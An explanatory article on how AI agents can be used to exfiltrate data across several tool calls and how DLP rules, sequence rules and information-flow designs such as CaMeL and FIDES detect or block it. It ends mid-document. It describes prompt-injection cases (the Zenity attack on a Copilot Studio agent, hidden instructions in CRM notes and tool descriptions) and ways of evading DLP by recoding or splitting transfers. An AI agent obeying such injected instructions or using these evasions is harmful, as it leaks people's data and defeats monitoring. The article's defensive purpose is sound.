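# Agentic investigators for multi-step data exfiltration: how they work, and their false-alarm and coverage limits

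## What is multi-step data exfiltration by an AI agent?

Data exfiltration means moving data out of an organisation's control without authorisation. Employees have long done it with forwarded mail and USB sticks, and intruders with stolen passwords. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as mail, databases and file storage, can do it too. In multi-step exfiltration, the agent reads data with one tool, reworks it and writes it with another. The organisation may allow each of these actions, but together they move the data out of its control.

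MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists this as *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. An adversary gets sensitive information into the input of a tool that can write data, even one with no flaws of its own. The tool then sends the information to an inbox, document or server the adversary controls "as part of a seemingly legitimate action".

### The CRM transfer

Suppose a sales employee works with an agent that can access a cloud file store and the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of the company's customers and its dealings with them. In one session the agent exports 4,000 customer records, turns them into a table and writes the table to a drive outside the company's tenant. A tenant is an organisation's own account space in a cloud service, separate from personal accounts in the same service.

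Each of the agent's actions is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name, the arguments passed to it and the result returned. The ordered record of the tool calls in one session is a trace. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it as

$$\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_m), \qquad s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t),$$

where $m$ counts the calls, and each step $s_t$ puts together the name of the tool ($a_t$), what the agent passed to it ($u_t$) and what came back ($o_t$). The CRM transfer has $m = 3$. An invented log of it might run as follows.

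| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | CRM: export records | object: contacts; limit: 4,000 | 4,000 rows, held as item r-81 |
| 14:02:19 | Table: convert | input: r-81; format: CSV | customers.csv, 4,000 rows |
| 14:02:31 | Drive: write file | file: customers.csv; account: 5519 | success |

Real logs contain more than this. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, includes a sample record of a tool call with the tool's name, arguments and result. The record also identifies the agent, the person the agent acted for, and the conversation. An analyst can use the conversation identifier to group the three lines into one session.

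They can also contain much less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for such records, recommends recording the tool's name but makes the arguments and result opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A system on those defaults would log three tool names, but not the number 4,000 or the destination. Other logs can supply some of the missing detail. Salesforce, whose CRM many companies use, logs the type of each bulk job and the number of records it processed. The receiving drive presumably keeps a log too, but that log belongs to someone else's account.

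### Four histories behind one trace

At least four different histories could leave these three lines behind.

Data exfiltration by an AI agent can be ordinary insider theft carried out through the agent. For example, an employee who has resigned and starts at a competitor next month tells the agent to copy the customer list to her personal drive, and the agent copies it.

An agent can exfiltrate data even when nobody inside the company wants it to. For example, an outsider can put a sentence in the notes field of a CRM record, and the agent may treat it as an instruction when it reads the record for an ordinary task. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads redirect it to someone else's goal. Business records are a natural place to hide such instructions because customers and strangers can often write in them. SecurityWeek reported on a similar method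 involving Jira, a system for tracking work tickets, in which an attacker uses a ticket to instruct a connected coding agent to harvest credentials and send them out.

In the third history, the agent makes a mistake. The employee asks for a working copy of the list for a spring campaign. He has connected both his work drive and his private one, and the agent saves the copy to the private one. Nobody meant any harm, but this counts as exfiltration because customer data has left the company's control without authorisation. MITRE's entry would not cover it, because it assumes an adversary.

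In the last history, a manager has approved the handover of these accounts to a contractor who uses a personal drive. This may be poor practice, but it is authorised, so an alert about it is a false alarm.

The log records the destination's account number but not who owns the account or who agreed to the transfer. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports the same difficulty in an experiment on agents that save and later reuse notes that an attacker may have tampered with. A harmless agent that recalls a deadline and then emails its team performs the same operations as a hijacked agent that recalls something and emails it to a thief. Only the recipient's address differs, and the detector was designed to ignore addresses, so on harmless sessions it effectively tested whether the agent had recalled anything before sending.

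The CRM transfer is even harder, because an address outside the tenant appears in all four histories. Details such as the employee's request, the text of the CRM note, a resignation date or an approval ticket distinguish them, and these are mostly found outside the three calls.

### Two documented cases

The best-known theft of CRM data involving an AI product took place in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, and customers could connect it to their Salesforce databases. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, credentials that let one application act inside another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that an intruder used compromised tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large volumes of data from many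 companies. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The intruder stole the data in steps, starting with queries that only counted the accounts, opportunities, users and support cases in a database. Further queries fetched details of active users, 20 at a time in the published example, and up to 10,000 support cases. The intruder then searched the stolen data for passwords, cloud access keys and similar secrets, which Larsen and colleagues believe was the main aim. The intruder also deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, and Larsen and colleagues advised companies to check them for unusual activity by the Drift connection user. As in the CRM transfer, the thief looked like a company-approved integration inside Salesforce.

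An intruder carried out this theft, not an AI agent. Larsen and colleagues attribute the queries to the intruder, and the client names they list as signs of compromise include ordinary Python scripting libraries. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the theft to a "third-party AI agent", which is fair because the tokens came from there, but it could mislead readers into thinking the agent stole the data.

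In the second case an agent did act. Researchers at Zenity Labs built a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had promoted as a flagship example. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack, which ran entirely by e-mail and didn't require any employee to click on anything. The first messages got the agent to reveal the names of its knowledge files and tools. Another got it to send back the whole of one file, which had about ten rows in this simplified replica. The researchers then sent instructions to fetch records with the agent's own Salesforce tool and mail them to an outside address. The agent replied with dozens of full customer records, as many as would fit in one e-mail.

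This trace is shorter than the CRM transfer's, with one call that reads and one that sends, but the pattern is the same. It also comes from a demonstration in which the replica was connected to a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment, so no customer lost any data, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the report as sobering, despite stating an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports.

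Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, and four days later it rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. The original injections no longer work. Zenity Labs inferred from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier that filters out malicious prompts, and argued that attackers can always phrase an injection differently. This is plausible, but the post does not demonstrate a new injection that gets through.

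No agent acted in the real theft, and the agent in the other case was a copy in a test account. Together, the cases show that CRM data is worth stealing in bulk through a trusted connection and that an agent with the right tools can send it out. Neither case is evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary companies.

### The watched and the watchers

Security monitoring developed around people, each with an account and a set of habits. An agent makes this monitoring harder because it often works with a person's permissions. Microsoft (2026) describes an example as an attack pattern, without naming a victim. A finance team connects its agent, which helps analysts with suppliers' invoices, to an outside service that checks bank details. The service's developer then changes the description that the agent reads to learn how to call the service, hiding in it an instruction to fetch the last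 thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary to the attacker and gives the analyst an answer that shows no sign of this.

The invoice query ran with the analyst's permissions, and the outgoing call went to a server the company had already allowlisted. Anyone who looked only at the analyst's account would see an analyst reading invoices, which is her job.

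Monitoring therefore has to track both the person and the agent acting for them. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot products identify both, list the resources the agent accessed, and flag suspected injection. Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the data security firm Bonfy.AI, points out in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents are moving sensitive data. Do you know where?* that some agents have no person behind them at a given moment. He also claims that almost nobody audits what passes between one tool call and the next. He offers no figures and sells a product that does this auditing, so the claim is best read as a vendor's impression.

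The oldest and simplest monitor is the static rule, a fixed condition that gives the same result whenever the same fields match. Data loss prevention (DLP) software is built largely on such rules. It inspects data as it is stored, used or sent, and alerts or blocks when someone breaks a policy. A rule of this type can miss the CRM transfer because it checks the content of one action at a time. A static rule that covers several actions in order, or the path the data took, is called a sequence rule, for instance "a CRM export, then a write to an outside drive".

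A sequence detector is a model that gives a trace a score $f(\tau)$ for how likely the trace is to be malicious, and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. It does not need anyone to specify which order of actions is forbidden. An agentic investigator, which is built on a language model, forms hypotheses about the activity, queries records for evidence for and against them, and then decides whether to alert. For the CRM transfer, a sequence detector would return a score, while an investigator could look up who owns account 5519 and whether a manager had approved a handover. All of these systems depend on telemetry, the logs and events they use to determine what happened.

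### Counting alerts

Comparing monitors requires four measures, which a small example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a company audits 1,000 finished agent sessions, 20 of which involve exfiltration, and its detector flags 65.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are real cases, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

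The last two are easy to confuse, and vendors and buyers alike have reason to keep them apart. This detector leaves 95% of harmless sessions alone, and yet three of every four alerts on the analyst's desk are wrong, simply because there are so many harmless sessions for it to be wrong about. Abbasi and colleagues give the general relation. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

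$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

With $\pi = 0.02$, $R = 0.8$ and $F = 0.05$, precision is 25%, as shown in the table. At a prevalence of 10%, the same detector has a precision of 64%. A precision figure from a test therefore means little unless we know how common attacks were in that test. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of real sessions, and they calculate results for prevalences from 1% to 10%.

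The false-positive rate also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. Most look nothing like a theft, but a few, called hard negatives, closely resemble an attack. The approved handover to the contractor is one example. A company that hands accounts to contractors every week will have many of these among its 980 harmless sessions, so the same detector will raise more false alarms there than at a company that never does.

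## What do data loss prevention rules check, and where do they fail?

A DLP rule has a condition and an action. The condition can cover the content of a file or message, its label, destination, size or sender. The action is to log the event, warn the user or block the transfer. Microsoft's *What the DLP policy templates include* lists ready-made sets of rules for particular laws, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA. Administrators can adapt these rules.

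How a rule treats the CRM transfer depends on what the 4,000 records contain. Suppose each has a customer number, a contact's name and e-mail address, and the contract value.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest content rule looks for text that matches a pattern, which administrators write as a regular expression. Cisco Umbrella's *Credit Card Number* gives several regular expressions for payment card numbers, including one that matches a 4 followed by twelve more digits.

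Many harmless numbers have the same shape, so card rules add a checksum called the Luhn check. Number the digits $d_1, d_2, \dots$ from the right. Keep the digits in odd positions, double those in even positions, and subtract 9 from any doubled digit that comes to more than 9. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{odd}} d_i + \sum_{i\ \text{even}} g(d_i) \equiv 0 \pmod{10}, \qquad g(d) = \begin{cases} 2d & \text{if } d \le 4 \\ 2d - 9 & \text{if } d \ge 5 \end{cases}$$

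The number 4572 passes. Starting from the right, 2 stays as it is, 7 doubles to 14, whose digits add up to 5, the next 5 stays as it is, and 4 doubles to 8, for a total of 20. If someone swaps the middle digits and types 4752, the total is 2 + 1 + 7 + 8 = 18, and the number fails.

The check is good at catching typing errors like that one, but it's a weak test of whether a number belongs to a card. Whatever the other digits are, exactly one of the ten possible final digits passes, so about one in ten random numbers will pass.

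The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* requires 14 to 19 digits that match a card pattern and pass the Luhn check. It reports high confidence only if an expiry date or a supporting keyword, such as "card number", also appears within 300 characters. The rule's code gives its two confidence levels as 85 and 65. These are settings rather than measured precision percentages, since Microsoft's *Customize a built-in sensitive information type* tells administrators to lower the figure themselves if they remove the keyword requirement.

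A rule for card numbers does not fire on the CRM transfer, because the customer list contains none. A rule for e-mail addresses would fire, but it would also fire on almost any business document with a signature, so the company would have to add a threshold, such as 100 addresses in one file.

### Exact matches and fingerprints

A company can also search for its own data, as Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes. The company prepares a table of up to 100 million rows of sensitive values and uploads only their hashes. A hash is the output of a one-way function that always turns the same text into the same code. The software then hashes the strings in e-mails and documents and compares the results with the uploaded hashes, so the service never holds a readable copy of the table.

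Matching starts from a primary element, which must have a format that an existing pattern rule can recognise. When the software finds a primary element that is in the table, it searches nearby for supporting elements, such as the person's surname. For the CRM transfer, the customer number could be the primary element if it has a fixed format. The rule would then match a list of 4,000 real customers but not a file of similar-looking part numbers. Administrators can also set the software to ignore capitalisation and separators, so a missing hyphen need not prevent a match.

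Fingerprinting recognises whole documents. The software records the word patterns of a sample, such as a standard patent form, and looks for files that share them. This suits forms better than customer lists. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, the sample must contain between 256 and 204,800 characters. A list of 4,000 customers could therefore include only about 51 characters per customer, little more than a name and an e-mail address take up.

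Microsoft warns that small changes, such as a new footer or file format, can also prevent a 100% match. Administrators can instead accept partial matches by setting a threshold between 30% and 90% of the text. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but, Microsoft notes, may miss more real copies. According to Microsoft, fingerprints also fail on some files, including those that are password-protected, contain only images, or are larger than 4 MB.

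### Labels, destinations, amounts and users

Some rules check a file's sensitivity label instead of its content. A label is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to the file. According to Microsoft's guidance for Australian government organisations, pattern rules and exact matches can trigger labelling automatically. In the CRM transfer, however, customers.csv is a new file created from database records, so a label rule cannot match it unless the export tool or a later scan labels it.

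Rules on destination and amount are more promising here. Inforcer's *E8-IBP-PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)* documents a policy that looks for card numbers in content shared outside the organisation, with one rule for 1 to 9 numbers and another for 10 or more. A similar rule for a customer list would flag any file with 100 or more customer numbers that goes outside the tenant. A company could also set an earlier alert for any export of more than 1,000 contacts. That alert would fire on the agent's first tool call, 20 seconds before the data reached the outside drive, but it would also fire whenever the marketing team exported a mailing list that long.

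A destination rule must distinguish a work account from a private account in the same service. Both may use the same web address, so the software has to find the account's identity inside the request. In a survey that Netskope (2026) published, 88% of respondents said they could not distinguish personal AI accounts from corporate ones. Netskope sells security products for this problem. The question was about AI accounts, not drives, but the technical difficulty is similar.

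Rules about specific users mostly serve to let them do their work. Microsoft gives the example of a legal department that needs to send patents to other organisations. The company can exempt the department from the rule or let its staff override a warning by giving a business justification. An agent with a lawyer's permissions would presumably inherit the exemption, which an attacker could then exploit by hiding an instruction in a document.

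### What rewriting does to a match

When the agent converts the CRM records to a table, it changes only the punctuation between the fields. For example, an invented row might contain the customer number C-20417, the name Priya Nair, the address priya.nair@halden.example and the contract value £84,000. All four strings stay the same, so the e-mail pattern and the exact match still work.

The rules fail if the agent writes "Ms Nair looks after the Halden account, worth about eighty-four thousand pounds." The e-mail address is no longer there to detect. The surname is, but the exact match checks for a surname only after finding a customer number, and this sentence has none. A fingerprint fails because the sentence shares almost no word patterns with the original.

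A summary also loses information, which limits its value to a thief. A thief can't e-mail 4,000 customers using a paragraph about them, though the main points of a merger plan may be all a competitor needs. For a customer list, reversible changes are a more serious problem. The agent might write "priya.nair at halden dot example" and drop the hyphen and letter from each customer number, or encode the file in Base64, a standard way of writing any data as plain characters. The recipient can recover every address, but an ordinary pattern rule will find none unless the scanner reverses the change first.

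The table shows what each rule would do if the data left the company in one of these four forms. These results apply only when the software can read the transfer, and it often cannot.

| Rule | Raw records | Table | Reversible recoding | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card pattern | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| 100 or more e-mail addresses | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Exact match on customer number and surname | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
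| Fingerprint of a standard form | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| "Confidential" label, with no label on the new file | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Any write outside the tenant | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Export of more than 1,000 contacts | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |

Rewriting therefore defeats the rules that check content but does not affect the last two. However, those two give the same result for all four histories of the CRM transfer, including the handover that a manager had approved.

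Survey evidence suggests that companies are aware of the problem with rewriting. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Unified Data Security Report* (2026) puts the share of organisations that can reliably recognise sensitive data after modification at 9%. The figure comes from a survey, in a report that Netskope promotes, and can't replace a test that rewrites a set of files and counts how many a given product still catches.

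Some vendors overstate the weakness. Older DLP can still catch an agent that merely turns records into a table, so Netskope is wrong to say that AI makes it "powerless". Renaming a file doesn't change its content, and a scanner that unpacks archives can read a compressed file, but Cyberhaven's *How Does DLP Detect Data Exfiltration* (2026) claims that a renamed or compressed file no longer matches. Microsoft's *Purview*, a notice about scanning on Windows devices, describes finding card numbers in a Word document embedded in a spreadsheet. Cyberhaven sells a product that tracks where data came from, which would help when someone actually rewrites the content, but its renaming example makes the older method look worse than it is.

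### Where the sensors sit

DLP software can only apply a rule to data that passes one of its sensors, and there are four usual positions for them.

An endpoint sensor runs on a laptop or desktop computer. According to Cyberhaven, the sensor can observe copies to USB drives, text moved through the clipboard and uploads to personal cloud storage. It can often read a file before the computer encrypts it for sending.

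A mail gateway handles messages entering and leaving the company. The rules in Mimecast's *Content Examination* can search a message's header, body and attachments, and by default they require related items to be within 300 characters of each other.

A web proxy sits between the company's devices and the internet and must decrypt traffic to inspect uploads. Some applications prevent decryption through certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates they already trust. Cyberhaven names Dropbox as an example.

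The last position is the programming interface of a cloud service, through which a company lets the DLP software read files stored in the company's account. Coverage varies by service. Microsoft's list of places where Purview, its data protection product, supports exact matching includes SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams chat, Exchange mail and devices, but no CRM.

If the agent runs on the employee's laptop, the CRM data may pass an endpoint sensor and a web proxy. But many agents run on a provider's servers, so the records go from the CRM to those servers and then to the outside drive, bypassing the laptop, the mail gateway and the office proxy. The laptop handles only the employee's request and the agent's reply. A sensor on the company's own file store would not help, because the file arrives in somebody else's account. Unless the company has a control at the CRM or on the agent's platform,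 none of the rules in the table can fire. The Drift theft took a similar route, since the intruder queried Salesforce directly with stolen tokens.

In *Clarification on Purview DLP Coverage for Copilot “Computer Use” Data Exfiltration Scenario*, Raina (2026), a Microsoft customer, described what may be the same gap in June 2026. A user could ask Copilot to fetch a sensitive file from the company's OneDrive, open Gmail in an environment that Copilot controls, and upload the file. Raina reported that neither the company's endpoint rules nor its proxy block on Gmail triggered. A Microsoft moderator replied that the documentation described no control for this route and that they could not confirm whether one existed. This is one customer's account on a help forum, without logs or independent replication, but the result is what one would expect if the session never touched the user's browser.

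### False alarms on ordinary work

The same rules that miss the CRM transfer can also flag harmless documents. In an October 2025 forum post, *Microsoft Default Credit Card Number is not working effectively*, harish93 complained that the card rule was flagging transaction numbers, tracking numbers, receipts and Microsoft's own support tickets. The post gives no count of the errors, but the complaint is plausible because a large shop issues thousands of long reference numbers, and roughly a tenth of them will pass the Luhn check by chance. Those that also begin like a card number will match the rule.

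One reply recommended that the company act only on high-confidence matches, which require a keyword or an expiry date nearby. That should remove some false alarms, but Microsoft's published list of supporting keywords includes "transaction number" and "reference number", so a receipt that uses one of these common labels can still produce a high-confidence match. The reply also suggested exceptions for words such as "order" and "receipt". These would prevent more false alarms but could cause the rule to miss a real card number on an order form.

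Test data causes similar errors. Microsoft's rule ignores the card numbers that banks reserve for testing, but a developer who generates a thousand fictitious numbers that pass the Luhn check may trigger it. Exact matching can correctly identify personal data and still raise a false alarm, for example when the payroll team sends staff records to the accountancy firm that pays the staff. This happens because the software has no field that records whether the company agreed to send the data.

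These complaints are older than AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Nearly One Third of Organizations Are Struggling to Manage Cumbersome Data Loss* (2023) announced a survey on the burden of DLP, in which false positives were a main theme.

### The October 2026 survey

The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 433 IT and security professionals for *DLP in the AI Era* (2026). Among respondents who had experienced data loss, 16% said DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left.

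IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* gives the same figure, 16%, as a share of "reported detections" and adds that DLP caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left.

DLP may block far more than 16% of all attempted leaks, because a company whose software stops a hundred small leaks a week but misses one large one would probably name the large one as its most significant incident. Still, the 16% figure suggests that DLP often fails to stop the most serious leaks, at least among companies that have lost data.

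Respondents most often chose generative AI tools as an exfiltration risk, yet only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to those tools. This figure is harder to dismiss because it concerns a specific task that a company either can or can't do.

The Alliance produced the survey with its sponsor, Jazz, a DLP company that calls rule-based DLP "broken" and sells an "Agentic Investigator" as the replacement. Jazz benefits from a low figure for blocking, though that doesn't make the answers false. The survey did not test Jazz's product or anyone else's.

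### Why companies keep the rules

Hillary Baron of the Cloud Security Alliance told IT Brew that DLP is "more relevant than ever", because data now has more ways to leave. The practical advantages of DLP rules support her view. A Luhn check on a 16-digit number needs only a few additions, so a company can run it on every outgoing message. An analyst can also see why a rule fired. Microsoft's activity log, for example, can highlight the keywords that matched.

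Most importantly, a rule can block an action rather than only report it. According to the moderator who answered Raina, a company can stop Copilot from answering prompts that contain sensitive data, keep such prompts out of external web searches, and prevent Copilot from using files with certain labels. A label rule acts before the agent reads the file, so it doesn't depend on recognizing content that the agent has rewritten.

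DLP vendors now use behavioural analysis and language models to find unusual movements of data, according to IT Brew, which cites the research firm Gartner. A product sold as DLP may therefore do more than apply static rules.

Even a simple rule might have stopped the Zenity Labs demonstration, in which the agent e-mailed dozens of customer records at once. If the e-mail had passed through a gateway that checked outgoing mail for customer records, ten matching account numbers would have been enough to hold it.

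## Can a rule about the whole sequence catch it?

A static rule can catch a multi-step transfer. For example, the sequence rule "a bulk read from the CRM, then a write outside the tenant within an hour" is static, like every sequence rule, and it fires on the CRM transfer.

More exactly, the rule fires on a trace that contains two steps $i < j$ for which

$$a_i = \text{CRM export}, \quad n_i \ge 1{,}000, \quad a_j \in W, \quad d_j \notin D, \quad c_j - c_i \le 60 \text{ minutes}.$$

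Here $a$ is the tool, $n$ the number of rows it returned, $W$ the set of tools that write, $d$ the destination account, $D$ the tenant's own accounts and $c$ the clock time. The CRM transfer meets all five conditions, and the table conversion between the export and the write does not affect the match.

A simpler rule that flags any write outside the tenant would have caught this too. A sequence rule can never catch a transfer that a rule on its last step alone would miss, because it requires that step and the earlier ones. The sequence rule does raise fewer false alarms. Sales staff send price lists to customers' drives all day and the marketing team exports mailing lists, but far fewer sessions contain a bulk export followed by an outside write.

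The rule is also easy to evade. A thief can wait 61 minutes or have the agent export 900 records at a time. Administrators can lengthen the window or add up the rows over a day, but either change will flag more harmless sessions. The rule also needs the row count and the account number, and OpenTelemetry logs neither by default.

### Sequence rules in existing products

Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management, a product for finding employees who may be leaking data, includes sequence rules. *Create and manage insider risk management policies* sorts the steps into four categories: collection (such as downloading files), obfuscation (such as renaming them), exfiltration (such as e-mailing them to outsiders) and clean-up (such as deleting them). Administrators choose which sequences to detect and how many files trigger an alert. In one ready-made sequence, a user downloads files from a Microsoft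 365 location, obfuscates them and then exfiltrates them. In another, a user lowers a file's sensitivity label, downloads it and sends it out. Microsoft says the activities in this second sequence may not raise alerts individually.

Purview gives the whole sequence its own risk score, according to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*. The sequence can also include events that are normally excluded from scoring. For example, if administrators have excluded .png images and a user disguises a document as a .png, the event still appears in the sequence.

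These sequences probably would not catch the CRM transfer. Purview uses file names to connect the steps, but the agent's export produced a batch of records called r-81, and customers.csv appeared only at the second step. Microsoft's examples of collection involve files, such as those from SharePoint or a third-party cloud service. Microsoft says companies must first connect Google Drive, Box and Dropbox to its Defender product, but they can hardly do that for an employee's private account.

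A company can write its own rules for detecting sequences in a security monitoring system, which gathers logs from many products. These correlation rules look for events that share a field, such as a username, within a set time. Elastic's *M365 Purview Insider Risk Signal* turns Purview's alerts, along with signals from HR systems and door badges, into low-severity events that other rules can combine. A company could write a rule that links an HR signal about a departing employee to a CRM export under her name, but someone has to think of that combination.

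Google has a rule for AI agents in BigQuery, its service for storing and analysing large tables. The rule fires when an agent saves an organisation's data outside that organisation, including by copying or transferring it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists the detector as a preview, with BigQuery's data access logs as its source and High as its default severity. The sample alert in Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* identifies the agent, the SQL query, and the source and destination tables.

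This rule tracks data only within one action, because a single BigQuery job reads the source table and writes the destination. Rewriting the data would not help a thief evade the rule, but splitting the job might. If the agent reads the rows into its own memory and then writes them to a drive with another tool, no BigQuery job has an outside destination. Google also has detectors for exports to outside storage buckets, but all of them apply only to agents that run on its own hosting service, Agent Runtime.

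### Counting the chains

If a company's agents have 40 tools that read data and 25 that write it, there are 40 × 25 = 1,000 ways to read with one and write with another. Adding an intermediate step that can use any of the 65 tools gives 40 × 65 × 25 = 65,000 chains, and adding a second gives 4,225,000.

The single condition "any tool that reads customer data, then any number of other steps, then any tool that writes outside the tenant" covers all of these chains, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each one. Administrators only need to classify 65 tools. When the company adds a 41st reading tool, the number of chains with one intermediate step rises by 2,650, but the administrators add only one entry to a list.

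The broad rule's problem is that it fires on ordinary work. An agent that looks up a delivery date and e-mails it to the customer has read customer data and written outside the tenant. Requiring a minimum number of rows would exclude this case but not every harmless one. An agent might export 4,000 contacts for an internal report and then, 20 minutes later, save the office holiday rota to an employee's private calendar. The rule would still fire, even though no customer data has left, because it checks the order of the actions and not whether the data written outside is the data that was read.

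### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control solves this problem by labelling data at its source, keeping the label attached as the data moves, and checking the label at the destination. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the idea in 1976, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI agents.

One kind of label lists who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data $x$ and $y$, only those who may read both may read the result:

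$$S_{xy} = S_x \cap S_y.$$

If sales and marketing may read contact details, and sales and finance may read contract values, then only sales may read a table that contains both. Before a tool sends data with label $S$ to a set of recipients $R$, the software checks that

$$R \subseteq S.$$

In the CRM transfer, $S$ might contain the sales team's work accounts, while $R$ is account 5519. The check fails, so the agent cannot write the file. This one check covers all 65,000 chains because the label stays with the data whichever tools the agent uses in between. By default, anything the model writes after reading labelled data also gets the label, so even a summary with no customer numbers would carry the same restriction.

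The label has to list accounts rather than people. The departing employee from the first history is on the sales team, so if the label named her, her private drive would pass.

The other kind of label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Under the matching policy, an agent may take a consequential action, such as sending a file, only if it based that decision on trusted data. The employee's request counts as trusted, but the notes field in a CRM record does not. Once the agent has read a note with a hidden instruction, the software no longer lets it write to the drive.

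A company can require every transfer to pass the reader check, or it can allow a transfer that passes either check. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allow the second option for tools that send data out, because they consider a transfer acceptable if the decision to make it came from a trusted source. The table shows how the two options would treat the four histories of the CRM transfer, assuming the agent reads the text of the records only in the injection case.

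| History | Reader check required | Either check is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Departing employee gives the order | Blocked | Allowed |
| Hidden instruction in a CRM note | Blocked | Blocked |
| Agent picks the wrong drive by mistake | Blocked | Allowed |
| Manager approved the handover | Blocked | Allowed |

Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. both assume that the user is honest, because they mainly target prompt injection. A company worried about its own staff would have to require the reader check, which would also block the approved handover.

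### How CaMeL and FIDES work

Once a simple agent with these checks reads one untrusted e-mail, it can no longer take any consequential action. Two designs from 2025 avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

The first, CaMeL, comes from Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from documents and other sources. The software that runs the program tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. An instruction hidden in a CRM note can therefore corrupt a value, such as a customer's name, but it cannot add a step to the program.

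FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, lets the agent adjust its plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data, or open it, which triggers restrictions. In the CRM transfer, the 4,000 records could stay in a variable from the export to the final write.

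Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains, such as checking three e-mails and creating a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have a separate model read the e-mails and answer only yes or no. A policy can let the planning model act on that answer because a single yes or no cannot contain a hidden instruction.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

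FIDES had a larger drop in task completion in its own evaluation. Costa and colleagues ran 97 user tasks with GPT-4o and measured the share each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

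By the researchers' own count, which excludes cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against the agent without checks and none succeeded against any agent with them. But in banking and Slack, FIDES completed only about half as many tasks as the agent without checks.

Some of those failures are intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

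Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably lose fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, and again found a substantial loss of completed tasks, though the strongest models lost fewer. TACIT, another 2026 design, has no separate planner. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that its completion rates are comparable to CaMeL's, so the newer designs have not eliminated the loss.

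Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to the checks because the unprotected agent never needs permission to act. Many real agents must get a person's approval before every consequential action. When they required this of an ordinary agent running on o3-mini, it completed only 24.3% of the tasks without human help. FIDES, which needed approval only when a check failed, completed 50.1%.

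Prudentia, the same researchers' successor to FIDES, reached 59.1%. It gives the planning model the policies so that the model can avoid steps that would fail. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user approves the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions.

This is a good argument for a company that would otherwise require approvals, but a company that lets its agents work unsupervised would still lose the tasks that the checks block.

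### Missing labels

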